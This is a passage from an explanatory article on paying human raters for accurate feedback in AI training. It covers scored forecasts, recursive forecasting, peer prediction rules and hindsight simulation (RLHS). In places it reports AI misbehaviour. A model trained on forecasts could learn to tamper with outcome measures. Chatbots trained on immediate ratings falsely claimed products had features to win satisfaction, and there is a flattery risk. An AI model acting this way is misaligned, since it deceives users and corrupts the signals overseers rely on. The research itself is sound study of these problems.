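Forecasts are available as soon as preference labels are. A developer can train on a 30-day forecast today and pay the rater next month, when the outcome is known. The delay mainly weakens the rater's incentive, since a contractor may have left by then and may not trust the company to pay.

Some events would prevent forecasters from being paid. Lehmann describes a manager who asks staff how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter. Staff don't expect a bonus if the firm goes bankrupt, so each of them does best by forecasting zero risk. Forecasts of a global catastrophe have the same problem.

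For patches, a developer could avoid the wait by asking raters to forecast whether last year's patches survived. The developer could then pay them the same afternoon, provided they can't look up the answer. This also removes the selection problem, because the forecasts can't have influenced which patches the project adopted. But a developer who already has the outcomes could train on them directly, as *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) does with forecasts of real-world events. Old cases are more useful for finding and training good forecasters, who can then judge new responses.

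If the rater is an AI model, delay causes a different problem. A model that has only ever earned quick rewards may write long-range forecasts that look impressive today instead of trying to make them accurate. Arun, in *Recursive forecasting*, a proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests replacing one long forecast with a chain of short ones. To forecast an election on 7 November:

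1. In August, the model predicts the forecast it will make in September.
2. In September, it predicts the forecast it will make in October.
3. In October, it predicts who will win.

The developer scores each of the first two predictions against the next one, and the last against the election result. If the model can predict a mistake in its October prediction, it should also have a reason to correct that mistake by then, so its best strategy at every step is to predict the election result. A bias shared by every copy of the model can grow from one prediction to the next, although each biased step also produces an error that further training can reduce.

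Arun warns that the method is fragile if developers use the forecasts as a reward for training another model, because that model could learn to tamper with whatever measures the outcome. This is a serious limitation here because the whole purpose of collecting raters' forecasts is to provide such a reward.

### Choosing the wrong event

A forecast can also help cause the event it predicts. Maintainers who see a 90% forecast for a patch may leave it alone when they would otherwise have looked at it again. Developers can reduce this risk by hiding forecasts from anyone who influences the outcome.

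A worse problem is that the event may be a poor proxy for what the developer wants. A scoring rule encourages raters to forecast the stated event honestly, however badly the developer chose it. A patch may survive because nobody uses that part of the program. A customer who stops writing to a support chatbot may have solved the problem or given up. In Arun's example from AI safety, an AI forecasts which auditing method will work best. If researchers measure success on models they have deliberately trained to misbehave, the forecaster should name the method that catches those models, even if that method would miss real misbehaviour.

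Accurate forecasts do more harm than careless ones when the predicted outcome rewards bad behavior. Suppose raters predict whether a user will give a response a thumbs-up. If users reward flattery, the best forecasters will be those who can tell which flattering responses users will like, and training on their forecasts will produce a flattering assistant more efficiently than training on careless forecasts would.

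Later events are often better proxies for the quality of an AI's work. A programmer can find out within minutes whether a patch passes its tests, but cares more about whether it causes trouble over the next year. AI developers therefore have to balance the quality of the target against how long it takes to observe, and having raters forecast several events over different periods is probably safer than relying on one.

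### A model trained on readers' forecasts

The closest precedent for this approach is a method for teaching a model to express doubt. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to train a language model whose confidence readers could rely on, so that about 70% of the claims it called 70% likely would be true. They rewarded the model according to the forecasts readers made after reading its text.

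The researchers started with Llama 2 7B, an openly available model from Meta, and taught it to state its confidence. They generated eight paragraphs on each topic and had another model, Claude 2, summarise them, with high confidence in claims that appeared in most of the paragraphs and low confidence in those that appeared in few. They then fine-tuned Llama on the summaries.

The second stage used reinforcement learning:

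1. The researchers took a trivia question with a known answer and turned it into a request for a paragraph on the topic.
2. The model wrote the paragraph.
3. A reader saw the question and the paragraph, and gave a probability to each possible answer.
4. The model received the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the correct answer.

If a paragraph confidently states the wrong answer, the reader assigns almost no probability to the right one, and the reward is very low. A paragraph that gives the right answer a 30% chance gets a much higher reward. The model therefore does best by confidently stating the correct answer when it can, and otherwise spreading its confidence over plausible answers.

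The readers in training were language models, not people. Claude 2 made forecasts from sample paragraphs, and the researchers trained two smaller models to imitate it, one to list the possible answers and one to give each a probability. Those probabilities did not have to add up to 100%, so a reader could have given every answer a high one. The researchers subtracted a penalty for totals other than 100% and proved that a large enough penalty keeps the rule strictly proper. When computing the reward, they also set a floor of 0.01% on the correct answer's probability, which avoids the infinite losses that make the logarithmic rule awkward to use.

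People took part only in the final evaluation. The researchers tested 117 crowdworkers, kept the best 15, and later dropped five of them for poor agreement with Claude. The workers read paragraphs about 1,008 trivia questions and received a flat $0.85 per task, so their pay did not depend on their forecasts. The table shows the results with these readers. Calibration error is the average gap between how confident readers were and how often they were right, so lower is better.

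| Training | Accuracy of readers' top answer | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for correct answers, with no stated confidence | 59.6% | 0.404 |
| Fine-tuned to state confidence | 57.4% | 0.163 |
| Fine-tuned, then rewarded for readers' forecasts | 60.1% | 0.116 |

Most of the drop in calibration error from 0.404 to 0.116 comes from stating any confidence at all. Readers took the first model's plain statements as nearly certain, so its calibration error is almost the same as its error rate. The last step, from 0.163 to 0.116, is the fairer test of scored forecasts. That improvement is smaller, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly, but larger tests with simulated readers support it. In those tests, the last step reduced calibration error from 0.166 to 0.108 on trivia and from 0.313 to 0.213 on science exam questions, which the model had not trained on.

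The trained model also wrote differently, using a phrase such as "I estimate with 75% confidence" in almost every sentence of its biography of a racing car designer. The researchers didn't ask whether people liked this style. Many readers might prefer the smoother biography even with its false claims, and a reward based only on forecasts would not reflect their annoyance.

Band and colleagues show that a proper scoring rule applied to readers' forecasts can serve as a training reward, and that the benefit carries over from simulated readers to real ones. However, they used the score to reward the model that wrote the text, whereas a developer who pays for outcome forecasts would use it to reward the rater, and would train the assistant on the forecasts themselves. Their use of trivia questions also avoided the main difficulties of paying raters to forecast. The answers were known in advance,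 so there was no delay, and the researchers could score every paragraph, so no reader could gain by influencing which one was chosen.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have compared a model trained on preference labels with one trained on annotators' scored forecasts. Band and colleagues compared their model mainly with models trained for factual accuracy. They also tested Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained on preference labels, and it did worse, with 52.3% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.477 on trivia with simulated readers. But it was trained on different data and had not been trained for this task, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of preference labels. In their golden-question experiment, Liu and colleagues paid annotators a bonus for accuracy but still asked them which response was better. Wu and Hartline suggest that proper scoring rules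 for written answers might make RLHF harder to manipulate, but they tested their rules on students' peer reviews of homework and did not train a model with them.

Researchers could run the experiment on code by giving the same patches to three groups of programmers and spending the same amount on each group. One group would state preferences, and the other two would forecast whether each patch would survive, one for flat pay and the other for payments based on their Brier scores. The researchers would then train a model on each group's answers and compare how often projects reverted each model's patches and which model's patches other programmers preferred. Without the flat-pay group, nobody could tell whether an improvement came from asking a different question or from paying for accurate answers.

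## The case for scoring raters against one another

When a rater finds a chatbot's condolence message too breezy, the developer has no later event to check that opinion against. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) describes other cases where outcomes are a poor basis for scoring raters. An outcome may stay private, as when only a product's owner knows how often it breaks down, or it may arrive too late to motivate anyone. A rater may also control the outcome. For example, an admissions committee member who can veto an applicant can make their own negative rating come true.

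In all these cases the developer can still compare what different raters say. It can keep asking for preferences and training on them as usual, but base each rater's pay on how their answers relate to other raters' answers. This approach, called peer prediction, changes less of the training procedure than outcome forecasts do. Most people who designed these payments had product reviews and crowd work in mind.

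### Paying for agreement

The simplest scheme, called output agreement, rewards raters whose answers match. In 2004 von Ahn and Dabbish tried it in a computer game that showed two players the same picture and rewarded them for typing the same label. The drawback is that players earn the most by guessing what most people would say. In Lehmann's example, a player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx", because the other player probably can't tell which kind of lynx it is.

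Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a numerical example about products, which fits condolence messages equally well. In the condolence version, half the messages are good and half are poor. A good message pleases 85% of raters and a poor one pleases 45%, so raters like 65% of messages on average.

Suppose a rater dislikes a message. It is now probably poor (Bayes' rule puts the chance at 79%), but even poor messages please many people. The chance that the next rater will like it is:

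0.786 × 0.45 + 0.214 × 0.85 = 0.54

If the developer pays $1 for a match, the rater expects 46 cents for an honest answer and 54 cents for claiming to like the message. Raters who do like it also expect to earn more by saying so. If every rater gives the answer with the higher expected payment, the developer receives only favourable ratings, however bad the messages are.

*Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) shows that paying raters for agreement gives them a reason to be honest if each considers their own answer the one another rater is most likely to give. Two people counting the customers in the same restaurant at the same moment meet this condition. An unhappy buyer of a well-reviewed product may not, because they may suspect that they got a bad one.

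### Paying for an implied forecast

Miller and colleagues' solution is to treat each rating as a forecast of somebody else's rating, and to score the forecast. It works like this:

1. The developer establishes how often messages are good, and how often raters like good and poor ones.
2. A rater reports whether they like a particular message.
3. The developer uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely another rater is to like it, given that report. "Like" becomes a forecast of 71%, and "dislike" a forecast of 54%.
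4. The developer scores this forecast against the other rater's actual answer, using a proper scoring rule.

The table shows what a rater expects to earn under the logarithmic rule.

| The rater's real opinion | Expected score for saying "like" | Expected score for saying "dislike" |
|---|---|---|
| Likes the message | −0.60 | −0.66 |
| Dislikes the message | −0.75 | −0.69 |

A rater who dislikes the message believes there is a 54% chance that the next person will like it. When the rater answers "dislike", the developer submits that forecast for them, so under a proper scoring rule this answer gives them the highest expected score. The rater doesn't have to calculate anything, but does have to trust the developer to do the calculation correctly.

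The rater also has to trust the other raters, which a payment based on outcomes doesn't require. Honesty is best only if the other rater is honest too, a situation called a truthful equilibrium. The method also has other equilibria, including some in which nobody's answer depends on the messages.

The scores are all negative and close together. As with outcome forecasts, the developer can add a constant and scale them up until careful reading is worthwhile, but this gets expensive. A rater who says "like" every time without reading expects −0.656 per message, while one who reads and answers honestly expects −0.632. If reading a message takes 50 cents' worth of effort, each point has to be worth about $21, and the payment for a single message then varies by almost $19 depending on what the other rater says.

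Incentives can also fail when ratings arrive one at a time, because the last rater has nobody to be compared with and so has no reason to be honest. The rater before them knows this and may lose the incentive too, and so on back to the first. Miller and colleagues suggest scoring the last few raters in a ring. With ten raters, for example, the developer would score the eighth against the ninth, the ninth against the tenth and the tenth against the eighth, and reveal nothing until all three had answered.

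The main weakness is step 1, which requires the developer to know the 50%, 85% and 45% figures and every rater to believe them. Economists call such shared starting beliefs a common prior. If raters' beliefs differ from those figures, an honest answer may no longer earn the most. With the forecasts fixed at 71% and 54%, a rater earns more by saying "like" whenever they think more than about 63% of other people will like the message. Someone who dislikes it but believes that most people enjoy breezy messages can therefore earn more by lying. A developer could estimate the figures from old ratings, but it would first need to know that those ratings were honest.

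### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, found a way to pay raters without knowing their prior. The developer asks everyone two questions:

- Which response do you prefer?
- What percentage of raters will choose each response?

Each rater then receives the sum of two scores. The information score depends on the rater's own choice:

information score = ln(share of raters who chose it ÷ average predicted share)

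The average is a geometric mean, which means averaging the logarithms of the predictions. An answer earns a positive score if it turns out to be more common than raters predicted. The prediction score rewards accurate answers to the second question:

prediction score = sum over the responses of actual share × ln(predicted share ÷ actual share)

It is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

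Suppose 60% of programmers choose patch A, and all the programmers had predicted that 45% would. Choosing A scores ln(0.60/0.45) = 0.29, and choosing B scores ln(0.40/0.55) = −0.32. Everyone also loses 0.05 for predicting 45%, so the totals are 0.24 for choosing A and −0.36 for choosing B. A programmer who had predicted 60% would have lost nothing, while one who had predicted 90% would have lost 0.31.

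Patch A wins because more people chose it than the group had predicted. If the same 60% had chosen A but everyone had predicted 70%, A would have scored ln(0.60/0.70) = −0.15 and B would have scored ln(0.40/0.30) = 0.29. Under Prelec's method, an unpopular answer can therefore score higher than a popular one if people underestimated how many would choose it.

Raters should expect their own answer to be surprisingly common because people reasonably treat their own opinion as a small piece of evidence about everyone else's. In the condolence example, raters who dislike the message predict that 46% of others will dislike it, but raters who like it predict only 29%. Someone who dislikes the message will think the second group has missed something and that the average prediction is therefore too low, so they expect "dislike" to be surprisingly common even though they expect to be in the minority.

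The next table works this out for a large group of honest raters, from the point of view of one who dislikes the message.

| | The message is poor (79% likely) | The message is good (21% likely) | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who dislike it | 55% | 15% | |
| Average predicted share | 37% | 31% | |
| Information score for "dislike" | 0.38 | −0.73 | 0.15 |
| Information score for "like" | −0.30 | 0.22 | −0.19 |

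Under output agreement, this rater would have scored higher by lying. Here the honest answer scores better by 0.34, and the developer doesn't need to know how often messages are good or how often people like them.

The argument still assumes that raters share a common prior and that each of them learns from their own reaction in the same way. Answering takes longer because raters must also give percentages for every comparison. The calculation works only for large groups, whereas a developer usually wants a handful of labels per comparison.

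### Small groups

*A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) shows that the original Bayesian Truth Serum can reward lying when there are three raters. In its example, an item has a 70% chance of being good. A rater has an 80% chance of a favourable impression if the item is good and a 10% chance if it isn't. If the other two raters are honest, a rater with a favourable impression expects to score −0.45 by reporting it and +0.30 by denying it. A rater who predicts that 0% or 100% of the others will report a favourable impression can also lose an unlimited number of points.

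Their own version keeps Prelec's two questions but needs only three raters. To score the first of them:

1. Take the second rater's prediction, say that 34% of people will like the message.
2. Move it up if the first rater likes the message and down if they don't. The size of the move is the distance from the prediction to 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer, so 34% becomes either 68% or 0%.
3. Score the result against the third rater's answer under the Brier rule.
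4. Add a Brier score for the first rater's own prediction.

Under the Brier rule, the first rater expects to earn more the closer the adjusted forecast is to their own belief. After hearing the second rater's prediction, a rater who likes the message would put the true figure slightly higher. They therefore want the forecast to move up, and they can only raise it by saying "like". In the example above, the rater now expects to earn 0.79 from the adjusted forecast by answering honestly and 0.66 by lying. No rater can receive a negative payment.

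This version handles only questions with two possible answers. That limit hardly matters when raters choose between two responses, but it rules out ratings from one to five. Lehmann lists a later variant that allows more than two possible answers and works with groups as small as three raters.

### Doing without the second question

Faltings and colleagues drop the request for percentages. Their peer truth serum pays for agreement, but divides the payment by how common the answer usually is:

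payment for a match = 1 ÷ published share of that answer

In the condolence example, 65% of ratings are "like" and 35% are "dislike". A rater who dislikes a message expects a payment of 0.46 ÷ 0.35 = 1.33 for saying so and 0.54 ÷ 0.65 = 0.82 for lying. A rater who hasn't read the message expects 1 whichever answer they give, so the developer can subtract 1 from every payment and such raters will earn nothing on average.

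Raters do best by answering honestly under this rule if a rater's own reaction raises their estimate of how common that answer is by a larger proportion than it raises their estimate for any other answer. With two possible answers, this only requires that raters' opinions be positively correlated. Unlike Miller and colleagues' method, the rule doesn't require raters to update their beliefs in the same way.

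However, the published shares have to be close to what raters already believe. Suppose the developer has no ratings yet and publishes 50% for each answer, but everyone knows that people like about 65% of messages. A rater who dislikes a message then expects a score of 0.46 ÷ 0.5 = 0.93 for honesty and 0.54 ÷ 0.5 = 1.07 for lying. Faltings and colleagues prove that such lies are "helpful" if the raters' beliefs are more accurate than the published figures, because the lies move the figures towards the truth, and honest answers then start to score higher. The developer still couldn't train on the early labels.

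### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

A developer with many comparisons can instead estimate chance agreement from the answers themselves. Dasgupta and Ghosh introduced this idea in 2013. Two raters judge the same message, and each also judges a message that the other hasn't seen. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning*, a paper on paying people who contribute to jointly trained models, gives the minimum as two tasks per participant, with at least one of them shared. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) calls the shared task a bonus task and the others penalty tasks:

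score = 1 if the raters agree on the shared message − 1 if the first rater's answer to it matches the second rater's answer to a different message

Someone who dislikes the shared message expects to score 0.46 − 0.35 = 0.11 by saying so and 0.54 − 0.65 = −0.11 by lying. A rater who always says "like" matches the other rater equally often on shared and unrelated messages, so the two terms cancel and the rater's average score is zero.

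Correlated agreement extends this method to questions with more than two answers. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) explain in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that two answers count as agreeing if raters give that pair more often on the same question than on different ones. Four stars and five stars might therefore count as a match. The developer needs to know these patterns or estimate them from many answers.

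Another multi-task rule gives a stronger guarantee. It uses a table of how often each combination of answers occurs, and pays in proportion to the square of the table's determinant. For two answers:

determinant = P(both like) × P(both dislike) − P(only the first likes) × P(only the second likes)

The determinant is zero if the two raters' answers are unrelated. In the condolence example it is 0.4625 × 0.1625 − 0.1875 × 0.1875 = 0.04. If a rater reverses one answer in five at random, the determinant shrinks by 40% and the expected payment by 64%. No way of scrambling answers can increase the expected payment, whether or not the other rater is honest. But 0.04 squared is only 0.0016, so the developer has to multiply the result by a large number to make the payment noticeable, which also magnifies the effect of luck in a small sample.

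Recent proofs show that this guarantee can't be achieved with many fewer shared tasks. Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* that when questions have two possible answers, no rule can provide it with three or fewer shared tasks. The determinant rule is the only one that provides it with four or five, and other rules can do so with six. Kong (2026) proves in *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* that questions with n possible answers require 2n shared tasks, so a five-star scale requires ten. If one rater gives stars and the other answers yes or no, any rule with this guarantee pays the rater giving stars zero on average.

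The guarantee also assumes that raters treat each task separately. A rater could instead look at the whole batch before answering, for instance to make exactly half the answers favourable. According to *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (2026), honesty is still an equilibrium when raters can use such strategies, but it is no longer best regardless of what the other raters do.

For a developer of chat models, the most obvious drawback is that several people have to label the same comparisons. Developers who already collect several labels per comparison to measure disagreement would need few extra labels.

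### A rule for comparisons

Preference labels poorly fit the assumption in multi-task methods that all tasks are interchangeable before anyone looks at them. If people prefer patch A to patch B and patch B to patch C, they will probably prefer A to C, so an answer to one comparison gives information about the others. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) bases a payment rule on this.

Suppose one rater compares A with B. The developer finds two other raters, one who compared C with B and one who compared C with A. It records each answer as +1 if the rater preferred the first response named and −1 otherwise, and pays the first rater:

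payment = (own answer × answer on C versus B) − (own answer × answer on C versus A)

A rater who really prefers patch A to patch B has some evidence that A is strong and B is weak. They should therefore expect a third patch, C, to beat B more often than it beats A. Saying "A" scores 2 if the other raters report that C beats B and loses to A, −2 if they report the reverse, and 0 otherwise.

To see the size of the incentive, suppose the three patches have Bradley–Terry rewards of 0.8 for A, 0.4 for C and 0 for B. C then beats B 60% of the time and beats A 40% of the time. A rater expects +0.39 for saying "A", −0.39 for saying "B" and zero for picking at random.

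The rule assumes strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if most people prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, the majority for A over C must be larger than either of the other two. The Bradley–Terry model always satisfies this. A reward gap of 0.8 gives a 69% majority, and two such gaps add up to 1.6, which gives 83%. The assumption is therefore weaker than the one developers already make when they fit a reward model.

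Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium under this rule. Among equilibria in which all raters follow the same strategy, none pays better than honesty, and only the one in which everybody reverses their answers pays as well. The payment in effect depends on whether three answers are consistent. Honest answers sometimes form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, and basing answers on anything other than one's honest judgment can only make cycles more likely. Each rater needs to judge only one pair, but the developer may have to collect up to six times as many comparisons to complete every triangle.

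The researchers tried the rule on data from an existing survey in which 249 people had ranked ten kinds of sushi. They drew comparisons from these rankings, scored each person on 100 random triangles and averaged the results. With the real answers, more than 75% of people had a positive average payment. When the researchers replaced everyone's answers with coin tosses, about 50% did. Replacing only one person's answers also tended to lower that person's payment.

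They tested a related rule for social networks on their other dataset, from the music website Last.fm. The rule rewards people for agreeing with a friend and penalises them for agreeing with a stranger. Among 1,892 users, 32.3% listened to Lady Gaga. With real answers, more than 76% of users earned a positive amount, and the average was 0.37, compared with close to zero for random answers.

Both tests show that people's real tastes are regular enough for the rule to reward them. They are weaker evidence about whether the rule encourages honesty, because nobody in either dataset was being paid under it or had any reason to lie. The researchers compared real answers with coin tosses, which are easy to outscore, but a rater trying to earn more would be more likely to guess the popular answer. The sushi sample was also unusually uniform, consisting of women aged 30 to 49, mostly from the same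 part of Japan, who had spent more than five minutes on their rankings. The researchers chose them to avoid large violations of transitivity, though they report that the rule held up in other groups too.

The proof also assumes that nobody can tell in advance which response people will prefer. The programmer in the earlier example preferred patch B but expected 65% of others to choose patch A because short patches are easy to follow. This programmer should expect a third patch to beat B more often than it beats A, so under the rule they earn more by claiming to prefer A. Subtracting chance agreement doesn't remove the incentive to lie. If the developer shuffles the order of the responses, chance agreement is 50%, and the programmer expects 0.35 − 0.50 = −0.15 for answering honestly and 0.65 − 0.50 = +0.15 for lying.

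Prelec's method can handle this case because it compares answers with predictions about the same two patches. If programmers who prefer A predict that more than 65% will choose it, B should be surprisingly common. The second question is a nuisance, but the developer learns from it what raters already expected about a particular comparison. Under the simpler rules, the developer has to assume this.

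Chen and colleagues acknowledge a related problem when tastes are polarised. Some people buying a phone want the newest technology, while others want something cheap and stable. A rater from one group whose payment depends on two raters from the other may earn more by lying. Chen and colleagues expect their assumption to be reasonable for judging the quality of chatbot answers, but less so for political opinions.

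### When bonuses depend on a threshold

All the guarantees so far concern a rater's average score. But employers often prefer to pay a bonus to everyone above a certain score, and students who grade one another's work may care only about whether they get an A. A rater in either situation might accept a lower average score for a better chance of passing the cutoff.

This can happen with the peer truth serum. In the condolence example, matching on "dislike" scores 1 ÷ 0.35 = 2.86 and matching on "like" scores 1.54. Honest raters average 1.18 per message, while someone who says "dislike" every time averages 1. But suppose the developer scores one message and gives a bonus for any score above 2. An honest rater gets the bonus only if both raters dislike the message, which happens 16% of the time, while the rater who always says "dislike" gets it 35% of the time.

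Zhang and colleagues therefore propose a stricter standard, stochastically dominant truthfulness. For every possible threshold t, an honest rater must be at least as likely to reach it as a dishonest one:

P(honest score ≥ t) ≥ P(any other strategy's score ≥ t)

One standard for scoring raters against one another is that a rater who prefers higher scores should have no reason to lie, however the developer converts scores into pay. As with most peer prediction, this assumes that the other raters are honest. Zhang and colleagues found no existing method that meets this standard without strong assumptions about how raters' opinions are related.

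If a method rewards honesty and its scores have a minimum and a maximum, a developer can make it meet this requirement by paying raters in chances to win a prize, as Hossain and Okui did for risk-averse forecasters. For example, if scores run from 0 to 4, a rater who scores 3 has a 75% chance of winning.

But the lottery adds luck, which makes it harder to distinguish careful raters from careless ones. Zhang and colleagues measure this with "sensitivity", how much the average score rises with effort divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Splitting a rater's questions into several batches, running a lottery for each and averaging the results recovers some of the lost sensitivity.

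They also propose a method for two-answer questions that needs no lottery. The developer decides in advance how many answers of each kind will count, for example ten "like" and ten "dislike" out of 20. If a rater says "like" 13 times, the developer changes three of those, chosen at random, to "dislike" before checking how often the rater agrees with another rater. Claiming to like everything no longer helps, because the developer will reverse half of the answers. This half-and-half version distinguished effort better than the other methods that meet their standard in most of the two-answer settings they examined. With more than two answers, it keeps raters honest on average but no longer guarantees honesty under every threshold. A developer could presumably still train on the original answers and use the altered ones only to calculate pay.

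### Honest raters who are wrong

Peer prediction rewards people for reporting what they believe. Faltings and colleagues prove, for example, that as honest reports accumulate, the published shares approach the true distribution of raters' observations. If those observations are mistaken, the shares will reflect the same mistakes.

This is fine for the condolence message, where the developer wants to know people's opinions, but not for factual questions. Suppose a chatbot confidently gives the wrong deadline for a tax return, and 80% of raters honestly believe it. Comparing their answers won't reveal the error, and the raters who believe it may well earn more than the few who looked up the deadline. Under Prelec's method, those few can earn more if the others underestimated how many people would object, but that depends on what raters expected of one another, not on the tax rules.

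A developer could use peer prediction for disputes about tone and pay raters for accuracy on tax questions, with an accountant checking a random sample of the answers. The developer would then need to decide which kind of question each comparison contains, and many contain both. For example, a reply to a worried taxpayer can be kind and still give the wrong date.

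## The case for showing raters outcomes instead of asking for forecasts

A worried taxpayer who gets a kind reply with the wrong deadline will probably rate it highly at first, and much lower after paying a fine. Hindsight feedback therefore asks for the rating only after the rater has seen the outcome, or a simulation of it.

The fullest argument for doing this comes from Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. They start from the fact that advice usually helps or harms people through what they do with it:

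1. A rater who judges advice straight away has to guess how following it will turn out.
2. The rater bases that guess partly on the advice itself.
3. Advice that makes the rater too optimistic therefore earns a higher rating than honest advice.
4. Training on these ratings makes overoptimistic advice more common.

This can happen without anyone intending it. If the assistant produces a few exaggerations by chance, training will reinforce the ones that raters like.

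### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues define a user's utility as the sum of what the user gains and loses after the conversation, with later gains and losses counting for less. Nobody knows this figure when the conversation ends, so they distinguish two ways to estimate it:

- The foresight value is the utility the rater expects, given what they believe after reading the response.
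- The hindsight value is the utility a simulator expects, given what it predicts about the world.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and the shop's chatbot doesn't know whether a cheap model has it. The true chance that it does is 30%. Buying the television is worth 1 point if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't, and not buying it is worth 0.

| What the chatbot says | Customer's belief that it has 8K | What the customer does | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
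|---|---|---|---|---|
| The resolution isn't listed | 30% | Leaves | 0 | 0 |
| It has 8K | 95% | Buys it | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 | 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40 |

An immediate rating follows the foresight value and so rewards the false claim, but a rating given after the television arrives follows the hindsight value on average and so penalises the claim.

Developers can't always wait for the television to arrive, and they shouldn't let people act on bad advice just to collect ratings. Liang and colleagues therefore have a language model simulate the outcome, and they leave the conversation out of its prompt so that the chatbot can affect the simulated outcome only by changing what the customer buys. If the simulator wrongly puts the chance of 8K at 45%, buying is worth −0.10 no matter how enthusiastic the chatbot was. Liang and colleagues stress that the argument holds even when the AI's own model of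 the world supplies the outcomes.

An independent simulator's errors can still do harm. If the simulator put the chance at 60%, buying would be worth +0.20, and training would reward the chatbot for selling the television. The chatbot can't cause such an error, but over thousands of training examples it could learn which products the simulator overrates.

The rater also has to see far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues prove that if raters see N steps of consequences, the part they miss can change the comparison between two ways of behaving by at most:

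γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) ÷ (1 − γ)

Here γ is the fraction of its weight that a reward keeps with each further step. If γ is 0.9 and rewards range from 0 to 1, a rater who sees ten steps can miss up to 3.1 points of weighted reward, but one who sees 50 misses less than 0.05. Hindsight therefore suits advice whose effects appear quickly, or whose later effects a simulator can predict.

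### What hindsight changes in the training procedure

Raters who see outcomes can still answer "which response do you prefer?", and the developer can fit a reward model to their answers as before. With forecasts, the developer has to list the outcomes that matter and assign values to them, but here the raters make those judgments. If a programmer learns that patch A was still in place after 30 days but two customers reported the same crash again, she can decide how bad that is.

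But a single outcome gives less information than a probability. Suppose patch A has a 90% chance of surviving and patch B has an 80% chance, and a simulator draws one outcome for each. In 74% of draws, both patches survive or both fail. Patch A does better in 18% and patch B in 8%, so a rater who cares only about survival will sometimes prefer the worse patch by chance. These errors average out over many comparisons, but a good forecaster could convey the ten-point difference in a single label.

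Simulation also avoids a problem with paying for forecasts. Nobody can score a forecast about a response that is too dangerous to try, but a simulator can show the rater what might follow from it without anyone getting hurt. The label is only as good as the simulation, though, and for the most dangerous responses there will be few real outcomes to check the simulation against.

### Shopping, restaurants and courses

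Liang and colleagues tested the method on chatbots that advise people on products, restaurants and online courses. In each conversation, a customer chose between three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see the full list of features, which marked some as unspecified. The customer couldn't see the features and had to ask.

Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customers, simulated the outcomes and judged the service. For each comparison, a simulated customer:

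1. talked to the chatbots of two competing shops, with one required feature in mind
2. chose one of the three options at each shop, or none
3. in the hindsight version, learned whether the choice met the requirement
4. said which shop gave better service.

The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons in each of the three settings. They trained two small models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, using both DPO and reinforcement learning against a reward model (with PPO, a common algorithm).

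True utility was a score based on the customer's purchase. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose choice lacked the required feature scored −1. Anyone else scored the lowest price of a suitable option divided by the price they paid. If a customer needed 8K and the two televisions that had it cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one would score 1 and buying the other would score 0.77.

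The table shows results for the shopping version of Llama 2 7B. The researchers rescaled satisfaction to run from −1 to 1, like utility.

| Training method | When the judge gave feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediately | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
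| PPO | After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction was almost perfect, yet customers would have done better to buy nothing. The problem was worse with PPO than with DPO, perhaps because PPO keeps generating new responses and so has more chances to find ones that the reward model overrates. Hindsight raised utility above zero, to 0.18, still far from the maximum of 1. The last row supports the claim about independence, because most of the benefit remained when the chatbot's own much smaller model simulated the outcomes, even though it did so less accurately.

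In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback recommended a $1,010 model and said it had 8K, although the chatbot's list didn't give that model's resolution. The chatbot trained on hindsight feedback recommended a $1,438 model that did have 8K.

Training on shopping conversations also changed how the models behaved on other tasks. On a set of tests for invented facts, Llama 3 8B scored an average of 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with hindsight. Its tendency to shift its answers towards a user's stated preference rose from 0.685 to 0.700 with immediate feedback and fell to 0.667 with hindsight. These changes are small, but they suggest that training a model to exaggerate about products does not improve its honesty on other subjects and may harm it.

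### The study with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people through Prolific and had each shop with one of two chatbots. Both were versions of Llama 3 8B trained with DPO, one on immediate feedback (RLHF) and one on hindsight feedback (RLHS). Participants received a product requirement, asked about features and prices, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5, and then buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

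| | RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer who looked only at the first row would have seen almost no difference between the two chatbots and would have slightly favoured the worse one. The researchers also found no significant correlation between the first rating and true utility among people who used the RLHF chatbot. They did find one among people who used the RLHS chatbot, presumably because people who hear the truth can tell whether they are getting what they want.

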